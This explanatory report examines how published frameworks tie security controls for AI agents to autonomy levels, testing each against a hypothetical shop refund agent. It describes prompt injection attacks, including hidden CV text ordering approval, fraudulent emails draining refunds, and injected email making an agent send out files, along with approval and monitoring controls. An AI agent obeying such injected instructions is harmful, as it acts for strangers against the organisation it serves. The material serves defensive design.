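# Tying security controls to how much autonomy an AI agent has

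## Why security guidance ties controls to an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. Software that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, refunds the money and sends a reply is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts the reply is not. Since 2025, government agencies, cloud providers, industry bodies and researchers have published guidance on securing agents. Much of it recommends stronger controls the more an agent may do unsupervised, the harder its actions are to undo and the more systems it can reach. Many of the proposals sort agents into levels or tiers and attach controls to each. This raises the questions of whether anyone can define the levels precisely enough to base controls on them, and how the levels would apply when the user, not the maker, decides how much freedom an agent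 has.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI emphasizes independence from the user in its definition, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that calls one tool and a program that pursues a goal over many steps can therefore both be called agents, although they need quite different protection.

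### From a tool call to a real action

A language model produces text, which cannot by itself change a bank account or a database. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how an application turns that text into actions. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured block that names the tool and fills in the inputs, such as an order number and an amount. The application's code reads that block, runs the operation and returns the result to the model. The model then outputs either another tool call, which repeats the process, or a final answer, which ends it.

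The model never runs anything itself, so whoever writes the surrounding code can put a check between the model's request and the action. The code can refuse the call, cap the amount, hold it until a person agrees, or log it. There is less room for such checks when the vendor, the company that supplies the agent or its model, also runs the tool. Anthropic's servers run web search and a few other tools, and the application normally sees the call only after it has finished. A check written by the deployer, the organisation or person that configures and runs the agent, would then come too late to stop the call.

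The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two properties that determine what an agent can do through this loop, its action space and its autonomy. The action space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action space than one that can also write to it, and an agent that operates a whole computer through screen, mouse and keyboard can do nearly anything a person at that computer could. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without a human approving or intervening. It depends on the agent's instructions (a fixed procedure leaves less to decide than "use your judgment") and on whether people approve every action, only significant ones, only critical ones such as large payments,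 or none.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and operating environment. A very capable model can run with a person approving each step, and a mediocre one can run alone overnight. Autonomy is appealing as a basis for controls largely because people choose it and can change it.

Reversibility depends on the action. IMDA points out that an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong hour, but it can't unsend an email to an outside party, and a change that triggers a contract or a sale may be hard to undo. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes action reversibility, which is whether someone can undo the technical change, from consequence reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo the harm that followed.

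### Controls and the attack they have to withstand

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) words the definition in several ways; its glossary entry for *security control* refers to safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Access limits, human approval and logging all qualify. A control baseline is the set of controls required of every system in a given class. NIST's *control baseline* entry treats this set as a starting point that an organisation then tailors. For US federal systems, Ross and Pillitteri set out three baselines, for low, moderate and high impact. A scheme that ties controls to autonomy levels in effect proposes new baselines that classify systems by autonomy.

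Least privilege is an older principle. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines it as giving a user or program only the access its assigned tasks require. A deployer can apply it to an agent without classifying the agent by how autonomous it is.

Prompt injection makes these measures more urgent for agents than for ordinary software. In this attack, someone tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats the text as an order. David C compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection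 by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model does not distinguish between them because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

The worst an attacker can do by steering the model is whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Filtering incoming text makes a successful attack less likely, but only limits enforced outside the model cap the damage.

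### Why one set of controls does not fit every agent

In May 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that applying the same governance to all agents, whatever their autonomy and scope, can cause them to fail. It predicted that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of gaps they discovered only after incidents. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, Gartner argued that strict controls on every agent over-restrict the simple ones, which slows delivery and pushes staff towards building unofficial agents, while uniformly light controls leave the autonomous ones exposed. Gartner recommends grading agents by autonomy into four levels: observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously.

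The 40% is a forecast, and the measured losses from strict controls are less dramatic. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested a system that blocks anything an agent's add-on "skills" attempt unless a permission list allows it. Across 124 runs, the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. The entire drop came from one coding agent, Codex; Claude Code and Gemini CLI did as well as before. That is a real loss, but it is far from making the agents useless. The permission lists came from manifests generated for the skills, so the result supports restrictions fitted to the work more than a uniform lockdown.

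IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that people who must watch agents constantly grow numb to alerts and start to trust the machine by default. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between security and interruptions in agent products. An "always allow" button spares the user interruptions but silently widens what the agent may do, and automatic approval inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) helps only if somebody configured the sandbox correctly. Screening that interrupts the user just for risky actions is the only method that promises both few interruptions and high security, but no production system in the paper's survey had adopted it. Such screening scales controls to each action instead of to the agent as a whole.

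Controls that are too light are already common. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a structured inventory of an agent's components and powers, reports scores for how well existing agents' records would let an investigator reconstruct an incident. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6 out of 100, while agents built around document retrieval averaged 21.0.

There is a good case for varying controls from agent to agent, but it does not show that they should vary with autonomy. Suppose a software company has an agent that can read any file to diagnose faults without supervision, but cannot change files or reach outside systems. A second agent has administrator rights on the company's live servers, and a person approves each command. The file reader ranks higher on a scale of autonomy, but its most likely failure is a wrong diagnosis, while one careless approval of the second agent's commands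 could delete a customer database. The approver may also have little information, because most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line.

IMDA similarly treats autonomy and action space as separate axes. The file reader is harmless partly because it cannot send data anywhere. If it had an email account, a prompt injection could make it send every file it reads to a stranger, even though its autonomy would be the same.

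### The precedent from driving automation

Many autonomy scales are modeled on J3016, a driving automation standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels classify how a person and a driving automation system divide the work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. They also specify who takes over when the system fails or leaves the conditions for which its maker designed it. The standard calls those conditions, such as road type, weather, speed and area, the operational design domain.

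| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3, conditional | Drives, within its design conditions | Takes over on request |
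| 4, high | Drives, and handles its own failures, within its design conditions | Need not supervise or take over |
| 5, full | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | Need not supervise or take over |

SAE International describes J3016 as a convention for clear communication, and it contains no safety requirements. SAE says that failing to meet a level's definition does not make a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe". The levels are also not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. The standard avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it inconsistently and partly because even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands.

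Proposals for agents borrow the numbering of SAE J3016 and add rules about controls and oversight that the standard leaves out. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) openly models its six levels for agents on the six for cars. According to Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the car levels are appealing because controls, oversight and accountability scale with them. Regulators and insurers may well use the SAE levels to write such rules, but J3016 does not contain them and offers no evidence that a level number is enough to base them on.

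Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the J3016 taxonomy and found a gap between what it provides and what these groups understand and need. They also concluded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to devise. The 2021 text remains in force, although the joint ISO/SAE edition (2021) is now marked "to be revised".

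### The refund agent and three tests

We can compare schemes that use different terms by applying them to the same example. Suppose an online shop runs an agent that starts whenever a customer email arrives. The agent reads the shop's order records and decides whether the customer is owed a refund. It pays refunds of up to $200 without approval, asks staff about anything larger, and emails the customer with the outcome. The shop can change the $200 limit in the settings.

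This agent is ordinary. IMDA lists payments above a set amount as a typical point for human approval, and Reavis gives the example of an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000. The shop's agent can only read orders, pay refunds, and send email. The shop may not be able to recover a mistaken refund, and it cannot recall an email.

The inbox is the weak point because anyone can write to it. The $200 limit applies to each refund and not to the total, so fifty fraudulent emails that each extract $199 would cost the shop $9,950 before any employee saw a request. For such cases, David C endorses the rule that a model handling a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Customers are not allowed to issue their own refunds, so the rule, taken literally, would remove the payment tool from this agent whatever the limit.

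Three tests show whether a scheme can turn facts like these into controls.

Two assessors working separately might give the same agent different levels. With the refund agent, an assessor who examines a $150 refund finds no human involved, while one who examines a $250 refund finds a human approving it. A scheme needs a rule for such mixed cases. This problem hardly arises in J3016, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent. SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify that level. Relying on the manufacturer's intent is tolerable when one company designs the feature and writes the owner's manual, but an agent often gets its model from one firm and its tools and limits from another. Reavis lists how to verify levels among the open questions.

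An autonomy level can define a baseline only if it determines the controls without further facts. Except at Levels 0 and 5, the driving levels need an operational design domain even to describe a feature accurately. *AgentRiskBOM* calls for least privilege, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs when an agent combines high autonomy with certain classes of tool. Regardless of autonomy, it also calls for limits on retention and access when an agent has lasting memory of sensitive data, and for approval before sending when an agent communicates with outsiders. "Acts alone within limits" would fairly describe the refund agent, but it omits that the agent handles money and that strangers write its input. A level that needs such facts added can still be one useful input to a risk assessment.

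An agent's autonomy level may not stay right when its settings or tools change. J3016 partly addresses this problem by assigning the level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one vehicle may offer cruise control at Level 1 and automated parking at Level 4. But this does not cover some of the ways agents change. If the shop raises its limit from $200 to $5,000, the agent still acts alone within limits, but a single email can now cost 25 times as much. If the shop adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, the agent can take more kinds of action at the same level of autonomy. The controls themselves can also change an agent's level. If a scheme requires human approval for highly autonomous agents, an agent that complies is no longer highly autonomous, and an assessor who returns the next day would have grounds to put it in a lower class with fewer controls.

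## Levels defined by the user's role, and autonomy certificates

The SAE levels describe how a driver and a car's driving system divide the work of driving. Feng and colleagues do something similar for AI agents in a June 2025 essay. They measure autonomy by how far developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels and adds that higher ones require more rigorous governance controls. IMDA also adapted the roles for Singapore's framework.

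### What the user does at each level

Feng and colleagues hold the agent constant and vary only the user's role. Their example agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1, the user is an operator who plans the research, and the agent helps when called on, for instance by summarising a report the user has opened. At L2, the user is a collaborator who edits a plan the agent has drafted, keeps some tasks and hands over others, and can take over the agent's work at any point. At L3, the agent leads and consults the user about which literature to explore. The user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take over. At L4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches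 an action that requires approval. At L5, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

Neighbouring levels can look similar. Before writing the final report, the L3 agent may ask the user what they want in the report, while the L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

| Level and user's role | Controls the level must have | Examples as of June 2025 |
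|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user manages the planning, and invokes or approves actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4, approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions; adjustable conditions for those requests | Devin, Manus |
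| L5, observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Used as a control baseline, this list would give the most autonomous agents the weakest controls, since an L1 agent needs a person's approval before it acts and an L5 agent needs only an off switch. The listed controls define an agent's level rather than compensate for the risk of operating at it. Feng and colleagues recommend L4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that storing users' passwords at that level raises security concerns. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a sealed-off environment. A company would need another source for guidance on how to protect an L4 agent.

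The levels describe only autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools, as a separate property called agency, much as IMDA separates autonomy from action space.

### Certificates that cap an agent's autonomy

The essay's main proposal for using the levels is an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would first prepare an autonomy case, which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer would submit the case and a working copy of the agent to a third party, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

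The third party would then run its own private tests. If the agent's behavior matched the case, the developer would receive a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent, the case or both. The certificate would be stored in the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents could read it.

A certificate would permit operation up to the stated level, but only with the model, prompts and tools that the agent had when tested, and in the same environment. Adding a tool that can change a database could invalidate the certificate, because the agent would meet new situations in which it might need approval. So could moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though a minor change might get a faster review.

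Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help evaluators decide what to test. Evaluators might focus on long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent, and on how an L2 or L3 agent decides when to ask the user. Certificates could also help people who combine several agents, since a group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions.

The proposal is poorly suited to securing agents that a deployer configures. The developer holds the certificate, but the shop in the running example sets its own refund limit. If raising that limit counts as a change of specification, every shop needs its own certificate and a new review whenever it edits the settings. If it doesn't, the certificate stays valid no matter how much money the shop can lose to a single email.

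An L4 certificate also would not guarantee that a person approves anything. The essay defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so one agent can act as another's approver. Two agents could keep their L4 certificates without a human seeing any of the requests. Feng and colleagues also concede that the step from L4 to L5 may change little. They write that an L4 agent that can generate its own revenue after a user's simple approval poses risks similar to those of an L5 agent that does so without approval.

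### Measuring the level

Certifying an agent's autonomy requires testing how much it involves the user, but the usual benchmarks measure whether it completes a task. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an assisted evaluation to find the least user involvement at which the agent still succeeds. The evaluator chooses tasks and a success threshold, then runs the agent without help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is L5. If it fails, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI system, starts approving or rejecting its actions, as at L4. The user becomes more involved in each round and logs what they did, and those logs determine the level once the agent succeeds. Establishing that an agent is L1 takes five rounds, so evaluators may start from the level they expect.

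The essay presents this as a sketch and reports no trial. The method would also make an agent's level depend on its competence, which the measure is supposed to exclude. Suppose two refund agents are both allowed to pay claims without asking anyone, and one of them gets a third of its decisions wrong. The accurate agent passes the first round and ranks as L5. The inaccurate one passes only after staff start rejecting its mistakes, so it ranks as L4 or lower, even though it has the same permissions and should worry the shop more.

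Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, come closest to a trial of the levels, although they calculate a continuous score:

Autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent set itself, and the consultation rate is the share on which it consulted someone else. The two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that set itself seven of its ten tasks and consulted the user on two would score 0.75.

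The team tested the score in 240 runs of a simulated beer supply chain, in which a language model managed each of four companies. In each run, they gave one company a prompt describing one of five user roles, from a user in charge at all times to one who could only watch. They used the five prompts equally often, yet the scores clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83 and a range of 0.33 to 0.97. The setup explains some of this, because every company began with three fixed goals and any subtask the model wrote for itself raised its score. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that prompt instructions alone can hold an agent at a low level of autonomy. The test could not measure how much help the agents needed, because the simulated user approved every request.

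A more discerning simulated user may be hard to build. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that requested a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. The image tool failed for both agents that took the job. One delivered files anyway, the other delivered only prompts, and the simulated user approved of both about equally. In an assisted evaluation, a standby user like this would let poor work through and make the agent look more autonomous than it is.

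*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigned the levels to 30 products from public documents and demos, without any testing. For platforms where customers build their own agents, it rated the most capable version a customer could readily configure, so a simple refund agent built on one could be well below the listed level.

Another approach is to read the agent's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rates ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, on five attributes: the actions an application can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, whether they consult a human, and how well people can observe them. Much of this is visible in AutoGen's settings. One setting controls whether an agent seeks human input always, never or only at the end, and another controls whether code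 runs inside a sealed container. Seven of the ten applications never consulted the user, and eight could run arbitrary code.

Three researchers rated every application, which makes this a rare test of whether assessors agree. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.64 overall. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which the framework's settings do not reveal. The low agreement on actions is a problem for basing security controls on such ratings, since what an agent can do largely determines how much damage it can cause. Cihon and colleagues also could not settle whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a cheap preliminary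 check, but object that it misses how user and agent actually interact.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile instead of a single level. They grade it from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Autonomy alone would not distinguish AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They give both a 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy and Claude a 3, because AlphaGo can affect nothing outside its game. An agent's profile changes whenever someone adds a tool or deploys the same model differently, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reassessing each deployment regularly.

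The levels of similar-looking scales do not match, either. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale as equivalent to L2 on the scale of user roles. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent compared several scales, including a 2023 one by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3, the reverse of their order on Feng and colleagues' scale.

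Lassiter and Bent conclude that most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks, though they give no count. They agree with Feng and colleagues that evaluators should measure how much involvement an agent requests. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), for example, uses a language model to grade transcripts for autonomy, and an agent loses marks when the user has to correct its course. A low mark therefore shows that the agent needed correcting, but it isn't evidence that anyone had restricted the agent.

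### Permission as a separate decision

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that starts from how much autonomy an organisation is willing to be accountable for. They say Feng and colleagues describe human roles clearly but give no procedure for judging an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it a certain level of autonomy. Their own scale has five Allowed Autonomy Levels.

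| Level | What people do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Call the agent for each task | Carry out one bounded task per call |
| A2, "instructions on" | Make the decisions and take the actions | Recommend, without acting |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Carry out workflows whose actions need approval, are reversible or come with measures to limit harm |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits in advance, and handle exceptions | Pursue the goals without approval of each step, even where actions are irreversible |
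| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Run operations within those policies |

To assign a level, reviewers first rate what the system can technically do, from C1 (returns a result when called) to C5 (can run an entire operation). This rating limits the level, so a C3 system can receive at most A3. Reviewers then use the company's existing questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is not acceptable, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

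Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to operate at A1 to A3, where people can still catch a bad recommendation or stop and usually reverse an action. From A4 upwards, nobody supervises the individual steps, so safety depends on whether the designers foresaw the problem, and the company must justify this autonomy much more thoroughly. The expectation is not based on a survey, but the paper's two deployed systems fit it. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable enough for A4 but runs at A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review some 20,000 field reports a year. The company keeps it at A2, one level below its ceiling, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

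An allowed autonomy level reflects more of the factors that security depends on than a user role does, because reversibility and impact help determine it. The level also results from a risk assessment, and choosing A3 already means choosing supervision. The framework therefore avoids the circularity in which adding an approval step moves an agent to a lower class with fewer controls. But a company cannot use the level as a shortcut to its controls, because it must first assess the risks and safeguards to determine the level.

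Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they leave studying how judgments vary to future work. Some of the wording could confuse reviewers, because an A1 agent may carry out a task when called, but an A2 agent may only advise, and permission to act returns at A3.

### The refund agent under these schemes

A user's role can differ from one action to the next. For example, staff are at most observers of the refund agent's small payments, but approvers of its large ones. The definition of L4 covers this mixture, because an L4 agent seeks approval only under conditions that the user may set in advance. Two assessors would probably both choose L4.

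They would agree because L4 is so broad. The agent would be L4 whether the shop cut the limit to zero, so that every refund needed staff approval, or raised it to $1 million, so that in practice none did. The agent has the two controls that L4 requires, approval for consequential actions and adjustable conditions, but neither would stop the fifty fraudulent $199 refunds.

The assessors must also assume that the shop is the user. The essay defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which here is arguably the customer who sends the email. The customer approves nothing and cannot switch the agent off, so none of the five roles fits them.

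Under the ExxonMobil framework the agent is probably C3, since it reasons and calls tools to complete a task that people have defined. That caps it at A3. But it pays small refunds without approval, and the shop may not get the money back. A lenient reviewer would accept the $200 limit as a measure that limits harm and assign A3. A strict reviewer would treat irreversible payments that nobody approves as A4 behaviour, which is above the agent's ceiling. That reviewer would tell the shop to require approval for every refund or let the agent only recommend them. The framework at least makes the shop consider whether it can recover a mistaken payment.

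Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale doesn't give the refund agent a single level either, because the agent fits both level 3 and level 4. At level 3 an agent does most tasks alone but relies on people for critical decisions, and at level 4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight in all others.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) avoids the problem by attaching controls to individual actions. The agent can plan freely but cannot execute designated high-risk actions on its own authority. Each of these actions can go ahead only after separate, authoritative sources have confirmed its preconditions and a fixed policy has checked the result. For the shop, the order system might confirm that the customer paid, and the warehouse that the goods came back, before any refund was paid. An email with hidden instructions could not supply either confirmation,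 however autonomous the agent was. The approach exists only as a proof of concept, with examples from software deployment and medical prescribing, and someone still has to decide which actions are high-risk.

Any level that relies on approval depends on the approver paying attention. Feng and colleagues list the prevention of "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for L4. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real level is higher than its configured level. It asks for evidence of how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen displays the consequences. It also recommends mixing materially wrong proposals in with the ordinary ones, and blocking the resulting actions, to see whether reviewers notice. The shop could run this test by sending its staff a few unjustified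 $250 refunds. If they approved them all, the agent would still be configured as L4, but no one would be checking refunds of any size.

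## Amazon's four scopes for agent security

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025 by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts agents into four "scopes" and lists security controls for each. This is closer to a lookup table than ExxonMobil's process is, because ExxonMobil's reviewers have to assess an agent's risks before they can assign it a level.

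The scopes combine an agent's action space, which AWS calls "agency", with its autonomy. AWS defines the two much as IMDA does. Boundaries and permissions limit agency, while oversight and controls on behaviour limit autonomy. AWS adds that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, for example when it can perform many actions but needs approval for each.

AWS's definitions of agency and autonomy overlap at one point. To illustrate agency, AWS contrasts an agent that follows a workflow people designed with one that works out for itself how to reach a goal. But these agents differ in how much they decide, which falls under AWS's definition of autonomy.

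### One scheduling agent in four versions

AWS uses an agent that arranges meetings as its example for every scope.

| Scope | Agency | Autonomy | What the scheduling agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no agency | None: reads only, in fixed steps | None: a person starts it | Finds times when both people are free; the user books the meeting |
| 2, prescribed agency | Limited: can change systems and use several tools | Limited: a person approves each change | Recommends a time, and sends the invitation once the user agrees |
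| 3, supervised agency | High: can change several systems and choose its tools | High: works alone once a person starts it | Books the best time without asking |
| 4, full agency | Full: comprehensive access to systems | Full: starts itself and runs continuously | Reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books it unprompted |

The boundary between Scopes 2 and 3 depends on human approval. The original text requires approval at Scope 2 for "all actions of consequence", so someone could argue that a $20 refund is too minor to need it. *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, an AWS post for public bodies and regulated companies, places an agent in Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific change.

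Scopes 3 and 4 differ mainly in what starts the agent. At Scope 3, the scheduler acts when the user asks for a meeting, while at Scope 4 it responds to a summary that another agent wrote, without anyone asking for a meeting.

### What each scope adds

AWS groups its controls into six dimensions: identity; data and memory protection; audit and logging; controls on the agent and its model, such as isolation and content filters; limits on what the agent may do; and orchestration, which covers how the agent works with tools, systems and other agents.

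| Scope | Identity | Audit and logging | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authentication of users and services; read-only access to the necessary systems | Local activity logs, tracking of changes | Hard-coded constraints, fixed quotas |
| 2 | Verification of the people who approve | Records of recommendations, human decisions and the approval process | Changes to limits need human approval |
| 3 | Authentication of the agent; delegated authority to act for a user | Records of all actions and of the reasoning behind them | Limits checked and adjusted while the agent runs |
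| 4 | Continuous verification; attestation of the agent's identity | Continuous logging of behaviour, pattern analysis, automatic linking of incidents | "Self-adjusting boundaries" |

The first version of the scheduler needs little identity control beyond a logged-in user and permission to read calendars. Once it can send invitations, the system must also know who clicked "approve". AWS recommends multi-factor authentication for approvers and cryptographically signed approvals that expire. At Scope 3, the agent needs both its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its bookings from the user's, and authority to book in the user's name. Scope 4 is harder because the agent must book the Friday meeting as a particular user even though nobody asked for it. The controls therefore include checks throughout the agent's run and attestation, which is evidence that the agent is the software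 it is supposed to be.

These identity controls address the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions lets someone with fewer permissions benefit from them. AWS's web page *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* states that the goal is to ensure an agent never lets a person or system do more than they are entitled to do.

Logs need to record more as people see less of the work. A Scope 1 log shows that the workflow ran and whether anything changed. At Scope 2, the log also shows what the agent recommended and what the person decided. At Scope 3, no one has seen the action beforehand, so investigators must be able to reconstruct it. The governance post distinguishes a log of system calls, which shows that an agent changed a network access rule, from a log of the agent's prompts, reasoning and alternatives, which is needed to show why. At Scope 4, software searches the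 logs for unusual patterns and connects related events.

The limits column oddly pairs a read-only agent with hard-coded constraints and the most autonomous agent with boundaries that adjust themselves. Self-adjusting boundaries are the weaker defence if an attacker can influence the adjustment. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS's 2026 summary of its advice to NIST, recommends a firmer approach, a "security box" of fixed rules outside the model that determine which tools, operations and data the agent can reach. It also expects some of those limits to be permanent, however well the agent performs.

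The safest way to use the table is therefore to treat the controls as cumulative, so that a Scope 4 agent keeps the fixed limits of Scope 1. AWS does not say this explicitly. User authentication appears under the first three scopes but not the fourth, although AWS is unlikely to want anyone to remove it.

### Moving up and down the scopes

AWS says that at Scopes 3 and 4, people spend less time starting tasks and approving actions, but much more time auditing the agent, validating its behaviour and maintaining complex controls. AWS gives no figures, so a company cannot tell from the matrix whether the total human workload goes up or down.

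An employee who reviews a mistaken refund before it goes out can stop it, but an auditor who finds it a week later can only try to recover the money and prevent the next mistake. If an action can't be reversed, more auditing doesn't make up for removing the approval step.

AWS advises companies to start at Scope 1 or 2 and move up as their confidence and security improve, much as government guidance recommends gradual deployment. In *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework*, Medgyessy (2026) recommends Scope 1 agents in the first three months, Scope 2 in months four to six, Scope 3 for specific uses in the rest of the year, and Scope 4 only from the second year, for proven uses. Medgyessy works at AWS on cloud projects for the US defence department.

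The advice to NIST is to base an agent's freedom on its track record, which is stronger evidence than its time in service. The company records what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened afterwards. If the agent and the human keep agreeing about a type of operation, the company can review those operations after the fact instead of approving them in advance, and eventually let the agent perform them alone.

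Even this record can be misleading, because reflexive approvals, which AWS also warns about, look the same in the data as real agreement. Recording outcomes helps, but only if somebody finds out which refunds were wrong. Months of handling honest emails are also weak evidence of how the agent would handle a malicious one, so the attack exercises that AWS recommends are especially important for an agent with a public inbox.

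An agent can also move to a lower scope. In what AWS calls graceful degradation, restrictions tighten automatically when monitoring detects unusual or risky behaviour. The system may require more approvals, remove some actions or switch the agent off while people investigate. The shop could set its refund limit to drop to zero after ten refunds in an hour. The fifty fraudulent $199 refunds would then cost it $1,990 instead of $9,950, if all the emails arrived within that hour. But staff would need a working approval process immediately, so an agent at a high scope still needs Scope 2 controls in reserve.

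### Two properties on one scale

AWS's definitions allow for an agent with high agency and low autonomy, but none of its four scopes fits such an agent, because both properties rise together from none to limited, high and full. Singapore's framework treats them as separate axes.

The agent described earlier has administrator rights on a company's live servers but needs approval for each command. Its access resembles that of Scope 4 and its autonomy that of Scope 2. The rule in the governance post places it in Scope 2, whatever its action space, because a person approves every change. But the Scope 2 controls call for "read-mostly" permissions, which administrator rights exceed. A careful company might therefore cut the agent's rights, while another might decide that the controls were written for a different sort of agent and ignore them.

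The refund agent is also hard to place. It can change systems through only a few tools, which fits Scope 2. But it pays a $150 refund without approval, so under the same rule it must be at least Scope 3.

The agent could be Scope 3 or Scope 4, depending on how an assessor treats the incoming email. No employee starts the agent, and AWS lists starting in response to "environmental triggers" as a characteristic of Scope 4. The scheduler that reacts to a meeting summary is a close parallel. However, Scope 3 also includes agents started by an "upstream human-managed workflow", and a customer service inbox could count as one.

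One of them might argue that the customer is the human who starts the agent. That satisfies the wording of Scope 3 but defeats its purpose. A human start is reassuring when the human has the authority to make the request, and anyone can email the shop. The scopes depend on whether a person starts the agent, regardless of whether the company has reason to trust that person.

Scope 4 fits the text better, but it would burden a small agent with continuous identity verification and predictive monitoring. A cap on total daily refunds would protect the shop better, and the closest controls in the table, fixed quotas and predefined action limits, are listed under Scope 1. The goal of the identity controls is more useful here. Customers aren't allowed to issue refunds themselves, so an agent that issues one because a customer persuaded it by email is a confused deputy at any scope.

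### Huang's grid

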